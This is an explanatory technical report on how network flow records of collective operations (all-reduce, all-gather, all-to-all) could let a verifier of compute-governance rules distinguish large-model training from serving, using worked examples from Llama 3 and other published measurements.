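# Telling data-parallel training from model serving by collective communication traffic

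## What are collective operations, and why would a verifier watch them?

A collective operation is a data exchange in which every member of a group of accelerators takes part. Accelerators are the processors, mostly GPUs, that do the arithmetic for large AI models. A large model seldom fits on one accelerator, so engineers split it across several, which must then exchange intermediate results many times a second. These exchanges happen both in training and in serving, which means running the trained model to answer requests.

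Some laws and proposed agreements limit large training runs or require them to be reported, but do not cover serving. A verifier checking compliance has to find out which of the two a data centre is doing, and the owner will usually refuse to share the model, code or data. Network traffic is one thing the verifier could examine instead.

### Why one model occupies many accelerators

The most obvious reason to split a model across GPUs is memory. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran workloads on data-centre GPUs with 40 to 192 GB of memory each. A model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, also called weights) takes up 800 GB at two bytes per parameter, so even the largest of those GPUs could hold less than a quarter of it. Training needs even more memory, because the software also stores a correction for every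 parameter and the running records it uses to compute the next update.

Time is another reason to use many accelerators. An accelerator that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years for a training run of 10^25 operations, and ten thousand of them sharing the work perfectly would need about twelve days. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) puts training clusters at tens of thousands of accelerators. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (2026), a companion document by the same engineers, describes serving systems that span hundreds or thousands. Both documents name the network as the critical bottleneck.

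A replica is one complete copy of the model, whether it sits on one accelerator or on hundreds. A node is one server, often with eight accelerators. Short dedicated links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, join the accelerators inside a node. Data that leaves the node goes through network cards and switches, which carry much less data per second than those links. A pod is a set of accelerators joined by fast links and treated as a unit. It may be a single node or several racks.

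### What the machines are doing

Training repeats a cycle called the training step many times. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the software measures their error against the correct answers. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error changes with each parameter. An update rule called the optimizer then shifts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient has one entry per parameter, so moving it between machines means sending a lot of data.

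Serving uses only the forward pass, in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first output token (a token is a word or a piece of one). During decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, with a forward pass for each. The system keeps the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at each pass. Serving does not change the model's parameters.

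### The four collectives, with sixteen numbers

Suppose accelerators A, B, C and D hold four numbers each. The table gives the starting position and what each accelerator holds afterwards.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
| After reduce-scatter | 1111 | 2222 | 3333 | 4444 |
| After all-gather of those four sums | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | the same | the same | the same |
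| After all-reduce, from the start | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | the same | the same | the same |
| After all-to-all, from the start | 1, 10, 100, 1000 | 2, 20, 200, 2000 | 3, 30, 300, 3000 | 4, 40, 400, 4000 |

A reduce-scatter adds the four arrays position by position and leaves each member one slice of the sum. An all-gather gives every member the slices that the others hold. An all-reduce gives every member the whole sum, so it equals a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. In an all-to-all, each member sends a different number to every other member, which transposes the grid of numbers without adding any of them.

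Software can carry out an all-reduce in several ways. The usual baseline is the ring. *Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) defines it in a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols. In every round, each accelerator sends only to its right-hand neighbour, and D sends to A. To build the first sum, B sends its 10 to C. C adds 100 and sends 110 to D. D adds 1000 and sends 1110 to A, which adds 1 to get 1111. The other three sums travel round at the same time, each starting one place further along, so the reduce-scatter takes three rounds. Three more rounds pass the finished sums around the ring. The total is six rounds for four accelerators, or 2(N−1) for N accelerators.

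An all-to-all produces quite different traffic. Every member has different data to send to every other member, so a group of N needs N(N−1) separate transfers, which is twelve in the example and 4,032 for a group of 64. Someone who records only the sender, receiver, size and time of each transfer could in principle tell the two operations apart without reading the content.

How much of this traffic an observer sees depends on where they measure it. Suppose A and B are in one node and C and D are in another. A plain ring sends twelve numbers across the network between the nodes, six in each direction. If each node first adds up its own two arrays over its internal links, the nodes need to exchange only their subtotals, which are four numbers each way, for a total of eight. For this reason, Calabria and colleagues track the data volume that crosses the network port as a separate quantity, and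 they do not measure the links inside the node. An observer who taps only the switches also misses the traffic on those internal links.

### Four ways to divide the work

Engineers have four main ways of dividing a model or its work over accelerators, and each produces its own traffic.

In data parallelism, each replica of the model computes a gradient from its own batch of data, an all-reduce sums the gradients across replicas, and every replica applies the same update, so the replicas stay identical. This happens once per training step, though the software often splits the all-reduce into several smaller ones. In sharded data parallelism (commonly called FSDP or ZeRO), the workers divide the optimizer state among themselves instead of each keeping a full copy, and further stages also divide the gradients and parameters. The workers use reduce-scatters to combine gradients and all-gathers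 to collect parameters when they need them.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices over several accelerators. If each accelerator multiplies its part of the input by its part of the matrix, it gets only a partial sum for each element of the output, and these partial sums must be added together. The accelerators therefore exchange partial results within every layer, using an all-reduce or its two halves, reduce-scatter and all-gather. Because this happens so often, engineers mostly keep tensor parallelism inside a node.

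Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different accelerators. Each stage sends its activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, to the next stage, and in training each stage also sends gradients back to the previous one. These transfers are between two parties, so they are not strictly collectives, but an observer has to account for them because they share the network with the collectives.

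In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, commonly two to eight. Expert parallelism places the experts on different accelerators and uses an all-to-all to send each token's activations to the experts the router chose.

Large systems combine these kinds of parallelism. A developer with 1,024 accelerators might use tensor parallelism across the eight accelerators in each node and pipeline parallelism across four nodes, so that one replica of the model occupies 32 accelerators. The developer could then train 32 replicas with data parallelism.

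### The rule that needs checking

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations from October 2023 until its rescission in January 2025. Its reporting rules also covered computing clusters that combined more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 Gbit/s (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Ansari observes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical means of checking them.

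Proposals for international agreements go further. Scher and colleagues published one in 2025 that, as Rahman and Tajdari summarise it, would monitor training above certain thresholds and restrict or prohibit it, while allowing inference, the other common word for serving. An earlier report, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), takes as one of its three example goals verifying that known computing capacity is not being used for a large training run. Under any such rule, an operator runs the accelerators and claims to be using them for serving, and a verifier checks that claim.

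The most obvious evidence a verifier could ask for is the code and the model, but these are what the operator most needs to protect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protecting models, data and code from theft among the requirements of any workable scheme. It considers rival states, each unwilling to restrain itself without assurance about the other. Commercial cloud companies face a milder version of the same problem. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that they typically cannot, by design, inspect or retain a customer's code and data.

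A flow record avoids most of this because it leaves out the content of a transfer. It is a network log entry that gives the transfer's source, destination, start time, size and duration. For instance, it might show that node 12 sent 1.3 GB to node 13 within 40 milliseconds. These records can still hint at a model's number of parameters, which many developers keep secret, because the size of a gradient exchange grows with that number. But they reveal far less than a copy of the weights would.

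### Communication patterns as a candidate indicator

Several governance papers suggest looking at communication patterns. Heim and colleagues expected frontier-scale training in 2024 to stand out by its tens of thousands of accelerators, its fairly constant use of them, its limited internet traffic, and patterns of communication within and between nodes that correspond to the forms of parallelism. They learned from six interviews with commercial cloud companies that the companies often already collect such data to maintain and tune their services. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give a similar list and add that network switches could take the measurements. They cite Heim and colleagues on the subject, so their list is closer to a restatement of the same expectation than to a separate finding. Neither paper measured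 and compared the traffic of a training run and a serving system.

Other proposals would go further and capture or restrict network traffic. Baker and colleagues include network taps as one of six layers of verification. Devices vetted by both sides would intercept the data passing between chips and confidentially check it against the declared workload. This requires access to the content of the traffic, which is much stronger access than flow records provide. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway device for such capture. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting bandwidth between groups of chips, and also limiting the direction in which data can travel. Serving sends no gradients backward through the model, so an operator who declares which chips hold the early layers and which hold the late ones could accept a network that lets data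 pass only one way. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need custom networking equipment, and say it is unclear how well it would resist cheating.

None of these authors treats the classification problem as solved. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list as an open question whether anyone can reliably classify workloads as training, inference or unrelated to AI. They ask for methods that preserve customers' privacy, keep working as hardware and algorithms change, and withstand customers who add noise or split a job over several accounts. Baker and colleagues also list the analysis of tapped traffic as an unsolved research task. Some of the newest work uses other signals. Rahman and Tajdari classify workloads from counters built into the GPU, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current that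 the GPU draws.

Who the operator is matters a good deal. A cloud company watching a tenant controls the switches and the logs. The tenant can change only the workload, and doing so would probably slow it down. A state that hosts foreign inspectors controls everything except what the inspectors have installed. Scher and Thiergart point out that even the number of accelerators in a job, which is an easy clue in the commercial cloud, doesn't help against such a state, because one actor can split a large job into small ones that look innocent.

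A more basic difficulty, which would remain even if every operator were honest, is that training and serving use the same collectives. Scher and Thiergart list the communication pattern inside a server as a possible classifier but doubt its usefulness, because both activities benefit from parallelism within a server or pod. Suppose the 1,024 accelerators from the example above serve the model they have just trained, in the same layout. The tensor-parallel groups still combine partial results in every layer, the pipeline stages still pass activations along, and if the model has experts, the all-to-alls continue. A verifier who detects an all-reduce learns only that several accelerators are working on one model. To learn whether they are training it, the verifier needs to know how large the exchanges are, when they occur and which machines take part.

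## What traffic does data-parallel training put on the network?

Gradient exchange between data-parallel replicas is the obvious sign of training to look for, because replicas that only answer requests have no gradients to combine. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of the size, frequency and duration of these exchanges, and engineers have checked parts of this estimate on real machines.

### One training step in order

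In data-parallel training, each of n workers holds a full replica of the model on one accelerator. The workers exchange nothing during the forward pass. During the backward pass, they can start the all-reduce of the last layer's gradient as soon as they have computed it, while they compute the gradient of the layer before it. The first layer's all-reduce comes last, and the workers then update their parameters and start the next step.

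Data-parallel training sends its traffic during the backward pass, and the network is quiet during the forward pass and the update. The backward pass takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass because it needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. In a six-second step, the quiet part would last about two seconds.

When a replica occupies many accelerators, each accelerator holds only a fraction of the parameters and runs its all-reduce with the accelerators that hold the same fraction in the other replicas. A job with 32 replicas of 32 accelerators each has 32 all-reduce groups, all active at about the same time. Tensor-parallel and pipeline-parallel exchanges continue during both passes, so the accelerators still communicate during the forward pass, when data-parallel traffic is quiet.

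### How much each worker sends

Suppose the gradient takes up G bytes. The ring all-reduce cuts it into n slices of G/n bytes. A worker sends one slice in each of the n−1 rounds of the reduce-scatter, and one slice in each of the n−1 rounds of the all-gather. The total is

bytes sent per worker = 2(n−1) × G/n = 2(n−1)/n × G,

and each worker receives the same amount. The factor in front of G is 1 for two workers, 1.5 for four and 1.98 for 128, and it never reaches 2. Adding workers hardly changes what each one sends, so the traffic of a single accelerator gives little indication of how large the whole run is.

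The formula does not include batch size or sequence length, because the size of the gradient depends only on the number of parameters. *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (Anthony, Michalowicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two nodes of the Frontier supercomputer. Lengthening the training sequences from 512 to 4,096 tokens did not change the all-gather volume, but the volume sent between pipeline stages roughly doubled each time the length doubled.

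They also tested the formula on models with 19 million to 13 billion parameters by logging the collectives that the training software called. The logged volumes agreed well with the predictions. But the logs came from the software, not the network, most of the runs fitted on one node, and the logging prevented the software from communicating and computing at the same time. The test therefore supports the formula for total volume but provides little evidence about timing. Each run also began with a broadcast that gives all workers the same initial parameters. The broadcast's share of the total volume was smaller for larger models.

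### What sharding changes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how much memory sharding saves for a model whose parameters take up 140 GB. The gradients take another 140 GB, and the optimizer state, including a high-precision copy of the parameters, takes 840 GB. Without sharding, every GPU would need 1,120 GB. If eight GPUs split all of this evenly, each needs 140 GB.

The first two stages of ZeRO divide the optimizer state (ZeRO-1) and then also the gradients (ZeRO-2) among workers. Each worker needs the summed gradient only for the parameters it updates, so a reduce-scatter is enough. After the update, an all-gather gives every worker the new parameters. These two operations together move as much data as an all-reduce, provided gradients and parameters use the same number of bytes per value.

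ZeRO-3 and the full form of FSDP also divide the parameters among the workers. Before a layer's forward pass, the workers collect its parameters with an all-gather. After using them, they discard the slices they do not own. They gather the parameters again for the backward pass and then combine the gradients with a reduce-scatter (Meta, 2021). With two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter, each worker sends 3(n−1)/n times the size of the model, which is 1.5 times as much as in plain data parallelism.

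| Part of the step | Plain data parallelism | ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2 | ZeRO-3 and full FSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | nothing | nothing, or the all-gather left over from the last update | all-gather of each layer's parameters |
| Backward pass | all-reduce of gradients | reduce-scatter of gradients | second all-gather of each layer's parameters, then reduce-scatter of its gradients |
| After the update | nothing | all-gather of new parameters | nothing |
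| Sent per worker, relative to model size | 2(n−1)/n | 2(n−1)/n | 3(n−1)/n |

Under ZeRO-3 the network carries traffic during the forward pass too, and this change in timing matters more to an observer than the extra volume. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie et al., 2025) explains why Meta decided against ZeRO-3 for its largest Llama 3 model, and its reasoning shows how busy the network could become. Gathering one parameter brings in two bytes, and the forward pass then performs two operations with that parameter for every token. With 8,192 tokens per pass, the GPU does 8,192 operations per byte received. An Nvidia H100 at its peak speed could do almost 20,000 operations in the time a byte takes to arrive, so it would spend more than half its time waiting. Even at the lower speed that Meta's GPUs sustained, about 400 trillion operations per second,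 the link would be busy for nearly the whole forward pass, so this kind of training has no clear bursts on the scale of a step.

Message sizes change too. In Anthony and colleagues' ZeRO-3 runs on two nodes, training the 1.3-billion-parameter model sent parameters in many messages of a few kilobytes and gradients in messages of tens to hundreds of megabytes. A detector that counts only large transfers would miss part of the parameter traffic.

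According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3 with a form of FSDP that sharded the optimizer states and gradients but kept the gathered parameters after the forward pass, which avoided the second all-gather. Each step then had one all-gather and one reduce-scatter. Knowing that a job uses FSDP is therefore not enough to predict its traffic.

### Buckets, accumulation and overlap

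The backward pass produces gradients in many separate arrays, some of them tiny. Running an all-reduce for each would be slow, because a ring of 128 workers needs 254 rounds and network latency delays every round. At 20 microseconds a round, the latency adds up to 5 milliseconds even for an array of a few bytes. Software therefore collects gradients in buckets and starts the all-reduce when a bucket is full. Moving the data for a 100 MB bucket over a 400 Gb/s link takes about 4 milliseconds, which is comparable to the total latency. NVIDIA's documentation for its Megatron-FSDP library describes bucketing as tunable, with effects on memory, numerical accuracy and latency.

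Buckets split one large burst of traffic into a series of smaller ones without changing the total. With smaller buckets, transfers start earlier in the backward pass, come closer together, and leave less of the traffic for the end. Because the size of each transfer is partly the operator's choice, an observer can't reliably infer the size of the model from it without adding up a whole step. Other software settings also affect what a log records. Meta's communication library opened 16 network flows between each pair of GPUs instead of one, to spread the load over several paths, so a record of any single flow would contain only about a sixteenth of the data.

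Gradient accumulation lengthens the interval between exchanges. A worker divides its part of the batch into micro-batches, runs the forward and backward passes on each, and adds up the gradients locally. It exchanges the sum only after the last micro-batch. With k micro-batches, the exchange is as large as before but comes after k times as much computation, so the average traffic rate falls to 1/k of what it was. In DiLoCo and related methods, replicas train separately for many steps between exchanges, which lengthens the interval much further.

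Gradient accumulation saves less traffic when the workers have sharded more. Under ZeRO-3, a worker that discards parameters after use has to gather them again for every micro-batch. ZeRO-2 can similarly have to exchange gradients more often. Chu and colleagues describe a pipeline schedule that alternates between forward and backward passes, in which ZeRO-2 performs extra reduce-scatters to free memory, while ZeRO-1 waits until the last micro-batch to reduce gradients. They used ZeRO-1 with this schedule when each replica had enough sequences to process. Otherwise they used ZeRO-2 and ran all the forward passes before the backward ones, which avoids the extra reduce-scatters.

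Overlapping communication with computation sends the same bytes over a longer time at a lower rate, because the accelerators compute the gradients for the next bucket while one bucket travels. An observer would see the link jump to full speed while the accelerators wait if there were no overlap, and a low, steady rate through the backward pass if overlap were perfect. Real jobs fall between the two, because the first layer's gradient comes last and no computation is left to hide its exchange. Chu and colleagues could potentially hide most of the reduce-scatter behind the backward pass and the all-gather behind the forward pass. They also found that at larger scales the reduce-scatters slowed the pipeline's transfers, which gives operators a reason to be careful about how they spread them.

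The traffic remains periodic however the software arranges it within a step, because the same pattern repeats every step as long as the batch size and layout stay the same.

### The numbers for Llama 3.1 405B

To propose a bandwidth cap, Scher and Thiergart calculated the traffic from training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Meta used 16,384 H100 GPUs for most of the training. Each replica of the model was split across 128 GPUs, with tensor parallelism over eight GPUs and pipeline parallelism over 16 stages, so there were 128 replicas. Scher and Thiergart treat each replica as a pod, so only data-parallel traffic has to cross between pods.

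The length of a training step can be estimated from Meta's published throughput. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A batch had 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens, which requires about 4.1 × 10^19 operations. The GPUs sustained 400 trillion operations per second each, or 6.6 × 10^18 per second together. Dividing the operations per batch by this combined rate gives a step time of 6.2 seconds, which is a calculation rather than a measurement from a network trace.

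The gradients of one replica take up 810 GB at 16 bits per entry. Scher and Thiergart assume that each pod sends its gradients to a central server once per step and gets the average back. Each pod therefore sends and receives 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, which is 131 GB/s in each direction, or about 1 GB/s per GPU.

Two of Scher and Thiergart's assumptions make this figure low. They assume a central server, though they mention that a ring needs nearly twice as much traffic. They also assume 16-bit gradients, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that the workers reduce-scattered gradients in 32-bit precision to keep training numerically stable. At 32 bits, the gradients of one replica come to 1.62 TB. If the parameters came back at 16 bits, as is usual, the all-gather added another 0.81 TB. Scher and Thiergart chose 16 bits because they wanted a lower bound on the needs of training and expected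 future models to overcome the numerical problems.

The table shows the three versions. Meta's GPUs had 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) network links. The last two columns give the least time such a link would need to carry one step's data and the resulting duty cycle, the share of the step during which the link is busy.

| Assumption | Sent per replica per step | Average per replica | Average per GPU | Shortest burst | Duty cycle |
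|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central server, 16-bit gradients | 0.81 TB | 131 GB/s | 1.0 GB/s | 0.13 s | 2% |
| Ring, 16-bit gradients | 1.61 TB | 259 GB/s | 2.0 GB/s | 0.25 s | 4% |
| Ring, 32-bit gradients and 16-bit parameters | 2.41 TB | 389 GB/s | 3.0 GB/s | 0.38 s | 6% |

The bottom row is closest to what Meta did. Its figure is three times Scher and Thiergart's, so the correction strengthens their case that training needs far more bandwidth than a stream of tokens. The low duty cycle is less convenient for a verifier, because an operator could slow these links to a tenth of their speed and, with good overlap, still move the data within the step. On average, training uses only about 3 GB/s of the 50 GB/s available.

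Gradient precision also limits how well an observer could infer the model's size. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, exchanges gradients at the precision of the computation unless the user sets another, according to the blogger main-horse, who cites the documentation. The same number of bytes could come from a model with 32-bit gradients or from one with twice as many parameters and 16-bit gradients.

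The period depends on the number of GPUs and the batch size as well as the model. When Meta trained on 8,192 GPUs with the same batch and the same 128-GPU replicas, each GPU sent almost the same amount of data per step, but a step took about 11.6 seconds by the same calculation. Meta started with 4 million tokens per batch, soon went to 8 million, and doubled again to 16 million after training on 2.87 trillion tokens. On a fixed number of GPUs, each doubling would roughly double the period. An observer would see the period stay constant for a long time and then change abruptly.

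### How much of the network's traffic is data-parallel?

*MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026) breaks down the traffic of a training step by type of parallelism to find which traffic causes congestion. The system it describes relieves congestion by moving jobs between racks. The breakdown covers two models on 128 GPUs, with eight-way tensor parallelism, four pipeline stages and four replicas.

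| | Llama3-70B | GPT3-175B | Crosses the network between servers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor-parallel | 35.8 TB | 68.8 TB | no |
| Data-parallel | 840 GB | 2.1 TB | yes |
| Pipeline-parallel | 48 GB | 72 GB | yes |

Tensor parallelism produces by far the most traffic, but all of it stays inside the servers. Data parallelism produces much the largest share of the traffic that crosses the network. Zabreyko and colleagues report that it is 7.5 times the pipeline traffic for the Llama model and 29.4 times for GPT-3. The 7.5 looks like a misprint for 17.5, since the Llama figures are 840 GB of data-parallel traffic and 48 GB of pipeline traffic.

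These volumes appear to be calculated rather than measured. Llama3-70B has 140 GB of gradients at 16 bits. In a ring of four workers, each worker sends 1.5 times that amount, which brings the total to exactly 840 GB. The same calculation gives 2.1 TB for GPT-3. The large clusters were simulated, and the physical testbed had five GPUs. The table illustrates the formula well but cannot independently confirm it.

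Chu and colleagues, who trained Llama 3, describe the data-parallel volume as "comparable" to the pipeline volume. The difference probably comes from how Meta arranged the pipeline. Each GPU handled about eight separate stages of one layer each, instead of one block of neighbouring layers, so activations moved to another server after every layer. A replica processed 131,072 tokens per step, and the activations of one token take up 32 KB. If the eight GPUs of a tensor-parallel group shared each transfer, every GPU sent about 8.6 GB of pipeline traffic per step, against 19 GB of data-parallel traffic. On 8,192 GPUs, each replica processed twice as many tokens, so pipeline traffic was 17 GB, nearly equal to the 19 GB of data-parallel traffic. The share of data-parallel traffic depends heavily on the layout, so a verifier can't assume that most of the bytes between servers are gradients.

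Here too, the amount of traffic observed depends on where it is measured. Zabreyko and colleagues point out that a ring produces only one flow into a rack and one out of it, however many of its members are in that rack. The same holds for larger units of the network. Meta's cluster had groups of 3,072 GPUs behind a common layer of switches, enough for 24 replicas of the 405-billion-parameter model. If the ring passes through all 24 replicas before leaving the group, 23 of them send their data to another replica in the group, and only the last sends it outside. The group then sends out 2.4 TB per step, the same as a single replica, so the average per GPU falls from 3 GB/s to about 0.13 GB/s.

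### What measurements show about the bursts

*On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) gives the most detailed timing measurements, taken from a small experiment. Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million parameters, on four servers without GPUs, and recorded every packet at the servers with nanosecond timestamps. A round of training took about 2.5 seconds. As expected, each backward pass produced a cluster of bursts, and the forward pass produced almost no traffic. Within each cluster, the rates started high and fell in steps, because the model's last layers have millions of parameters and its first only a few thousand. Most language models have layers of nearly equal size and would not produce such steps.

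A close-up of ten milliseconds of the ring version's traffic showed the all-reduce of a single layer as six bursts per worker, three for the reduce-scatter and three for the all-gather, as the algorithm requires for four workers. In this case, an observer with precise enough timing could have recognised the collective and counted its members without reading the content of any packet.

The traffic volume matches the theory less closely. In a ring of four workers, each should send 1.5 times the 102 MB of gradients per round, or about 490 Mb/s on average if a round takes 2.5 seconds. The researchers measured about 410 Mb/s. Their recorder lost between 2 and 5 per cent of packets at the busiest moments, which explains only part of the gap. Rounds of 3 seconds would explain most of the gap.

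The study measured burstiness as a peak-to-mean ratio, which is the largest amount of data in any interval of a given length divided by the average amount for that length. For a single worker in the ring, this ratio exceeded 100 for the shortest intervals and fell below 40 for intervals longer than 3 milliseconds. In a second set-up, three workers sent their gradients to a central server, and the ratio was still about 60 at 5 milliseconds. The ring is smoother because it sends each gradient in smaller pieces. Counters that report only once a minute would average out both these bursts and the 2.5-second period.

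It is unclear how far the result applies to large models. The gradients were thousands of times smaller than those of Llama 3.1 405B, and the slow processors left the network idle for most of each round. Luangsomboon and colleagues expect GPUs to make the traffic burstier, because they would send the same data after a shorter computation. But large jobs overlap their exchanges with computation much more carefully, and they add pipeline traffic that fills the gaps between exchanges.

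Figures closer to production come from Alibaba, which published the traffic patterns of its training network in 2024. The poster *Reconstructing LLM Training Workloads* (Vogt, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a switch programmed to generate similar bursts for testing. The strongest pattern runs at 100 Gb/s for two seconds out of every nine, a medium one at 50 Gb/s for one second out of five, and a weak one at 20 Gb/s for half a second out of two. The bursts are synthetic, so they show what network engineers consider realistic and are not a new measurement. Each of the strongest bursts carries 25 GB, not far from the 19 GB per GPU calculated for Llama 3. The strongest pattern's duty cycle of 22 per cent is several times higher than the 6 per cent in the table above, partly because it runs at a quarter of the speed.

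Meta's report has no network trace, but its throughput figures suggest how steady the period would be. Throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day because of midday heat, which would change a 6.2-second step by about a tenth of a second. LLMPrism, a tool that reconstructs the timeline of training jobs from network flows, uses this kind of regularity. The data centre's power draw can also swing by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs wait for the same exchange. Checkpoints, in which the GPUs save their state to storage, add occasional bursts that go to storage servers instead of other GPUs. Failures and maintenance break the rhythm more often. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours on average. At 6.2 seconds a step, an observer would still see about 1,600 repetitions of the pattern between interruptions.

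## What traffic does serving a large model put on the network?

Accelerators that serve a model together pass activations to each other for every token they process. Serving traffic therefore grows with the number of tokens, whereas the data-parallel exchange in training depends on the number of parameters. The share of serving traffic that crosses the network between nodes depends mostly on how the operator has divided the model.

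### All-reduces inside every layer

A layer of a language model has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Tensor parallelism usually needs an all-reduce after each part, so every forward pass runs two per layer. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, give the size of the array that each one sums:

message size = requests in the batch × tokens per request × hidden dimension × bytes per value.

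The hidden dimension is the number of values that represent one token between layers. The number of tokens per request is the prompt length in prefill and one in decode.

*Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) works out the decode case for Llama 3.1 70B. With a hidden dimension of 8,192, a batch of eight requests and two bytes per value, each all-reduce message is 128 KB. The model has 80 layers with two all-reduces each, so one decode step needs 160 all-reduces, covering 21 MB in total. At an assumed 30 steps per second, that is 4,800 all-reduces per second. In a ring of eight accelerators, each one sends 1.75 times the message size per all-reduce, or about 1.1 GB/s.

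By the same figures, each accelerator sends 4.6 MB for every token, whether the token is in the prompt or the answer. If the model processes an 8,192-token prompt in a single pass, each all-reduce covers 134 MB and each accelerator sends 38 GB before the first output token appears. That is twice the 19 GB of data-parallel traffic each GPU sent per step when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. Small messages are therefore typical of decode but not of serving as a whole. Many servers split long prompts into chunks, which makes the messages smaller but leaves the total unchanged.

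Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues checked these counts and sizes on H100 GPUs running vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program (*Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, 2025). They sent single requests to three Llama models, each with a 128-token prompt and producing a 128-token answer, and recorded the collectives with a software profiler.

| Model | All-reduces in prefill | Size of each | All-reduces in decode | Size of each |
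|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | 57 | 786 KB | 7,239 | 6 KB |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 65 | 1,049 KB | 8,255 | 8 KB |
| Llama 2 13B (40 layers) | 81 | 1,311 KB | 10,287 | 10 KB |

Each pass has two all-reduces per layer, plus one for the step that turns tokens into vectors, as the formula predicts. For the 8B model, going from two GPUs to four did not change the number or size of the all-reduces. Once per token, at the end of each pass, the GPUs also gather their shares of the scores for every word in the vocabulary, which adds a somewhat larger message.

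Prefill and decode have almost equal communication volumes in Xu and colleagues' table. For the 8B model, the volumes are 68.2 MB in prefill and 67.6 MB in decode. Xu and colleagues conclude that decode dominates the volume, but in their table it dominates only the number of operations, by 127 to 1. Their formula makes volume proportional to the total number of tokens, so prefill produces most of the bytes in a service with long prompts and short answers. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reproduces one day of figures that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its service. Users sent 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion were already cached, and received 168 billion output tokens. That left 266 billion tokens for prefill, about 60 per cent more than for decode.

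### When tensor parallelism leaves the node

Xu and colleagues also measured how much serving slows when these all-reduces run between nodes. The time per output token rose from 0.86 milliseconds with the 3B model on four GPUs in one node to 11.56 milliseconds with it on eight GPUs in two nodes. At that slower speed, the GPUs still ran about 4,900 all-reduces per second, but each covered only 6 KB, so a GPU sent roughly 53 MB/s.

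Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and a node with eight 80 GB GPUs holds only 640 GB, so the operator has little choice but to split the model across nodes. Singhania and colleagues tested the 405B model on 16 to 128 GPUs and the 70B model on 4 to 32. They used the Perlmutter supercomputer, which has four A100 GPUs per node. For requests with long answers, they found tensor parallelism across all the nodes faster than a hybrid that used tensor parallelism within each node and pipeline parallelism between nodes. For long prompts and short answers, the hybrid did better when the batch was large.

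In their experiments with fixed batches, decode messages ranged from 128 KB to 1 MB. They also replayed part of a trace of real requests, with up to 256 in progress at once. At 256 requests, the formula gives a 4 MB message for the 70B model. vLLM can mix prefill and decode in the same pass, so messages also grow whenever a new prompt arrives. Message sizes on such a server would therefore rise and fall with demand.

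The partners listed in a flow log also depend on software. NCCL, Nvidia's standard communication library, switches between a ring and a tree depending on message size and the number of GPUs. Singhania and colleagues wrote a replacement in which the GPUs of a node first combine their data. Each GPU then exchanges its part with the GPU in the same position on another node, and the distance between the two nodes doubles every round. With eight nodes this takes three rounds between nodes, whereas a ring through all 32 GPUs takes 62. The replacement made inference with the 405B model up to 1.72 times as fast, so operators have a good reason to adopt something like it. If they do, a detector that looks for rings would miss the all-reduces.

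During decode, the links are often busy but carry little data. On eight A100s in one node, Mirzaei and Mitra found that communication took 30 to 40 per cent of decoding time at high degrees of tensor parallelism. The transfer rate during all-reduces levelled off at about 150 GB/s in decode and 250 GB/s in prefill, on links rated at 600 GB/s for both directions combined. Start-up and synchronisation take up much of the transfer time for small messages like those in decode, so a faster link would help decode less than prefill.

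### All-to-alls between experts

Expert parallelism needs two all-to-alls in each expert layer. The first, called dispatch, sends a copy of a token's activations to each expert the router chose, and the second, called combine, returns the results. The traffic per token is

bytes per token = experts chosen × hidden dimension × (bytes per value sent + bytes per value returned) × number of expert layers.

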